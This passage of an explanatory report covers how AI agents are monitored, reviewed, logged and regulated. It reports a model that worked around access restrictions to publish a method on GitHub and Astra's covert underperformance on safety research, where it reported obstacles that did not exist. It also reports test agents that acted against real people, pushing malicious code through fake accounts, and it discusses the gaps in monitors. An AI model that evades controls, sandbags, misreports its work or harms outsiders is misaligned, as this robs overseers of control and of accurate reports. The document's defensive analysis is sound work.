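If the alert and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, an hour passes before anyone stops the agent. That is fast enough for misconduct that builds up over days, but too slow for the 20-minute data theft described earlier, unless the company also holds outgoing files for about 53 minutes. The hour also excludes the time the monitor takes to surface the activity.

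OpenAI has a quicker system for a model that works alone for hours or days. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company withdrew internal access to this model after seeing failures that its tests had missed. It then built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each step separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

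OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

One of the earlier failures shows how little a late response can achieve. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had been told to post its results only on OpenAI's internal chat. After about an hour of trying, it got past the restrictions on outside access and published its method on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. The leak did little harm, but nobody could undo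 it, so the time to step in would have been during the hour of failed attempts.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI added a check on the model as a whole. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). This is a preventive control, but it works only if the model behaves in use as it did in the evaluation. OpenAI therefore also monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools for outside customers, which the company says takes significant computing power. Bensinger adds that OpenAI's extra security checks may sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

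OpenAI has used training pauses in a similar way. After the Hugging Face breach, it held back some of its larger reinforcement learning runs for longer than the two-week pause described earlier, until it had set stricter requirements for the systems they ran on. It restarted a large run on 28 August. The longer pause was a response to harm, and it also kept those runs from causing more under the old safeguards.

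*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes Google's policy of using delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions and blocking for high-risk ones. The company measures how much of its agents' activity it monitors, what share of the misbehaviour it catches and how quickly it responds. It has run a prototype monitor on a million coding tasks. Most of the flagged events came from agents that had misunderstood their instructions or were too eager to finish, not from hostile intent. Clearer instructions might prevent many such events, as they did in Ozer and Nti's experiment.

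Anthropic uses delayed review for its internal agents too, alongside the blocking classifiers that screen conversations with its public models.

### What outsiders can't assess

The research organisation GovAI examined what OpenAI and Anthropic disclose about this monitoring. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are invented records of an agent doing something harmful. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders can't tell from the published results how well the monitoring works overall.

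Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag a synthetic attack. But later filters can discard a flagged record before anyone reads it, and Anthropic doesn't report how many flagged records reach a reviewer. Suppose the monitors flag 95 of 100 synthetic attacks, the filters discard 35 of those, and reviewers wrongly dismiss another 12. Only 48 attacks would lead to any action, but the company could truthfully report a 95% detection rate.

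OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every case that employees have flagged independently. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. For example, if agents misbehave 100 times and employees spot only the five most blatant cases, a monitor that catches those five and 20 others gets a perfect score on OpenAI's measure but misses 75 cases.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a person, and the share of those that the person then escalates. It also says the synthetic attacks should resemble real ones, since a monitor may do well against easy fakes.

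It also recommends reporting the time between an attack and its detection. As the data theft example showed, a detection rate is a poor measure of how many attacks a company stops in time.

Developers have some reason to keep details of their monitoring private, because an attacker or a future model could learn from those details. But this is a weak reason to withhold the typical delay, which reveals little about what a monitor looks for.

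### Work that a model quietly left undone

OpenAI's monitors have also missed a problem that its staff noticed in their daily work. Astra was doing poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary preconditions, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project had been stuck for days until a researcher switched to a different model. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, dates the discovery to 20 August.

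To measure the problem, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

According to the OpenAI report that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment in the original cases. In most of those sessions, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less.

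Astra seems to have acted out of discomfort rather than according to a plan. IT之家 reports that the gap was still 4.7 percentage points after OpenAI excluded runs in which Astra openly refused or wrote that it would withhold help, but only 0.75 points after it excluded every run in which Astra expressed even brief ethical doubt. Some of the tasks, such as training other models to get past monitors, were ones a cautious model might reasonably decline. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to hinder safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives that Astra never wrote down. An open refusal would still have been better for the researchers, because they could have switched to another model at once.

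Blocking review wouldn't have helped much here. Poor work, like the invoice that the payment agent never pays, is mostly something the agent fails to do, so there may be no harmful step to block. Detecting it requires knowing what good work would have looked like. OpenAI's staff found out by giving the job to another model, and the paired tasks were a more careful version of the same comparison. A company could check routinely by mixing tasks it has already solved into the agent's work.

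The effect is also hard to spot in any one session. According to OpenAI's figures for employees' everyday use, reported by thezvi, Astra wrote that it would withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. These figures are probably underestimates, because they count only cases in which the model put its decision in writing.

### An attack found three days late

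On 28 July 2026, a security alert at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, showed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. It had given the models access to the open internet and switched off their developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

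In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

AISI's staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and stopped every run within an hour. But the misconduct had started on 25 July. In Schwartau's terms, detection took up to three days and response took an hour, so a faster response would have made almost no difference. The delay also let the problem spread, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

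The open-source project's main protection was an approval step that AISI had no part in. A maintainer must accept a stranger's code before it enters such a project, and this maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert.

AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran, and noticed the traffic only through its general security systems. It is now adding a monitor that can flag or block actions outside the scope of a test. It will also restrict which parts of the internet agents can reach, and require staff to justify any internet access. Restricting access is probably the more important change, since it works even if the monitor misses something.

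The incident is poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI also can't say to what extent the agents thought the people they targeted were part of a fictional scenario. The timings are more useful, because the alert would have come just as late if the agents had been more competent.

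AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are becoming more difficult to oversee, so monitoring may be harder in future.

### How long does it take to check an action first?

One argument for delayed review is that checking every action beforehand would slow agents down. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's requests to use tools. Aegis scans each request's contents, applies the company's rules, and then allows the request, blocks it or refers it to a person.

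The check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per request in a test of 1,000 requests, and 99% of checks took no more than about 23 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the delay would be hard to notice. A task of 1,000 actions would take only about eight seconds longer.

These figures are for an automatic check of a single request. The agent would wait longer if Aegis referred a payment to the accountant, or if a monitor used a second AI model to read the whole session. But for rules that a program can apply by itself, such as a spending limit, the time a check takes is no reason to prefer delayed review.

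Wrongful blocks are a bigger problem. In tests, Aegis wrongly blocked six of 500 harmless requests, or 1.2%. If such errors are independent, an agent that makes 100 harmless requests has about a 70% chance of being interrupted at least once. Anthropic's latest classifiers, which screen conversations, refuse far less often.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but a program that misses 6% of similar attacks would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 48. The testers also chose the attacks, whereas a real attacker would look for one that Aegis misses.

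### What should a log contain?

Aegis also keeps a signed record of each decision. Nian and colleagues argue that many AI agent logs are too incomplete to show whether an agent broke a rule.

Suppose the company requires a person to confirm every new account before the agent pays it. The log lists the time, amount and recipient of each payment, but not the confirmations. The accountant then can't tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule when it paid a new account, and more entries of the same kind wouldn't help. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record, and prove the fairly obvious but important point that one missing field can be enough to make a rule undecidable.

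A log can also be misleading if it leaves out failed attempts. In one of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the email and gets a person's approval. If the log shows only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did the job properly or was trying to get around the check.

The log also has to be trustworthy. Nian and colleagues grade logs by how well they resist tampering:

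- Anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed.
- Nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- Each entry contains a code calculated from the one before it, so a change to an old entry shows up in the later ones.
- A digital signature lets an outsider verify the log without trusting the company that kept it.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities and guidance with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives similar advice. Its companion report on AI agents, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), defines auditability as the ability of authorised people to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during a task and afterwards.

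The companion report divides the work among several parties. Developers should log an agent's actions and its reasoning, including plans it rejected, and let users inspect what the agent did on their behalf. The company that deploys the agent should protect the log from tampering and set up alerts based on it. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

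Detailed logs are themselves a risk because they may contain passwords, customer data or confidential messages. Bengio and colleagues note that Google, in its guidance, treats logs as a possible target for attackers and calls for protecting them separately.

They also recommend narrow permissions, human approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions, a stop switch that the agent can't tamper with, and ways to reverse consequential actions.

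### What does the law require?

Guidance in several countries recommends limiting agents' permissions in this way, but Bengio and colleagues say this guidance is not yet enforceable regulation. Logging is already part of the EU AI Act.

The table classifies the main duties in that Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It lists incident reports as detective because they reveal problems to the authorities.

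| Law | Preventive | Detective | Corrective |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Manage risks, build in human oversight and show compliance before sale | Keep automatic logs, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents | Fix, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Test the model, reduce serious risks and protect it from theft | Track and report serious incidents | Take corrective measures, which may include withdrawing the model if the European Commission requires it |
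| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan for reducing catastrophic risks | Report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers | Follow the plan's procedures for responding to incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar plan | Report safety incidents | Respond to incidents as the plan sets out |

Many of these duties don't apply yet. The EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since August 2026. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027.

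The high-risk rules include a clear example of an approval step. When a system identifies somebody remotely from their face or another physical trait, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. The rules also require that a person can stop a high-risk system when necessary.

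These protections probably wouldn't apply to the payment agent, because paying invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The company would have to decide for itself whether to keep a log or require approval.

The preventive duties for powerful models are much less specific. SB 53 requires developers to have a plan that covers catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, but it doesn't say which actions they must block. A developer could comply with a plan based mostly on delayed review, as long as the plan covers everything the law lists. This flexibility is useful while the technology changes so fast, but it makes the law's preventive effect depend heavily on what developers choose to promise.

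The deadlines for reporting incidents are much more precise. California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will give them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has happened. The EU's voluntary code of practice for powerful models sets deadlines from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

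Reports on this timescale mainly help other companies fix the same weakness and give regulators evidence for stricter rules. But the deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may have less to report than a careful one. None of these laws sets a maximum time for detecting an incident.

The laws also differ on near misses. Under the EU Act, a serious incident is one that has led to harm such as a death or major damage to property, so an attack that a monitor blocked usually doesn't count. California's definition also covers some cases in which nobody was hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

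Britain is starting with voluntary standards. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute doesn't want to impose requirements on developers, but hopes to agree practices with them that could later become formal standards. The business site Inc. Russia reports that AISI plans to publish drafts within weeks on topics including the monitoring of advanced models. It also reports that developers now set their own limits on acceptable risk, and that outsiders often can't check whether they keep to them. A standard that included GovAI's list of figures would at least let outsiders calculate whether a developer's alarms come early enough to stop anything.
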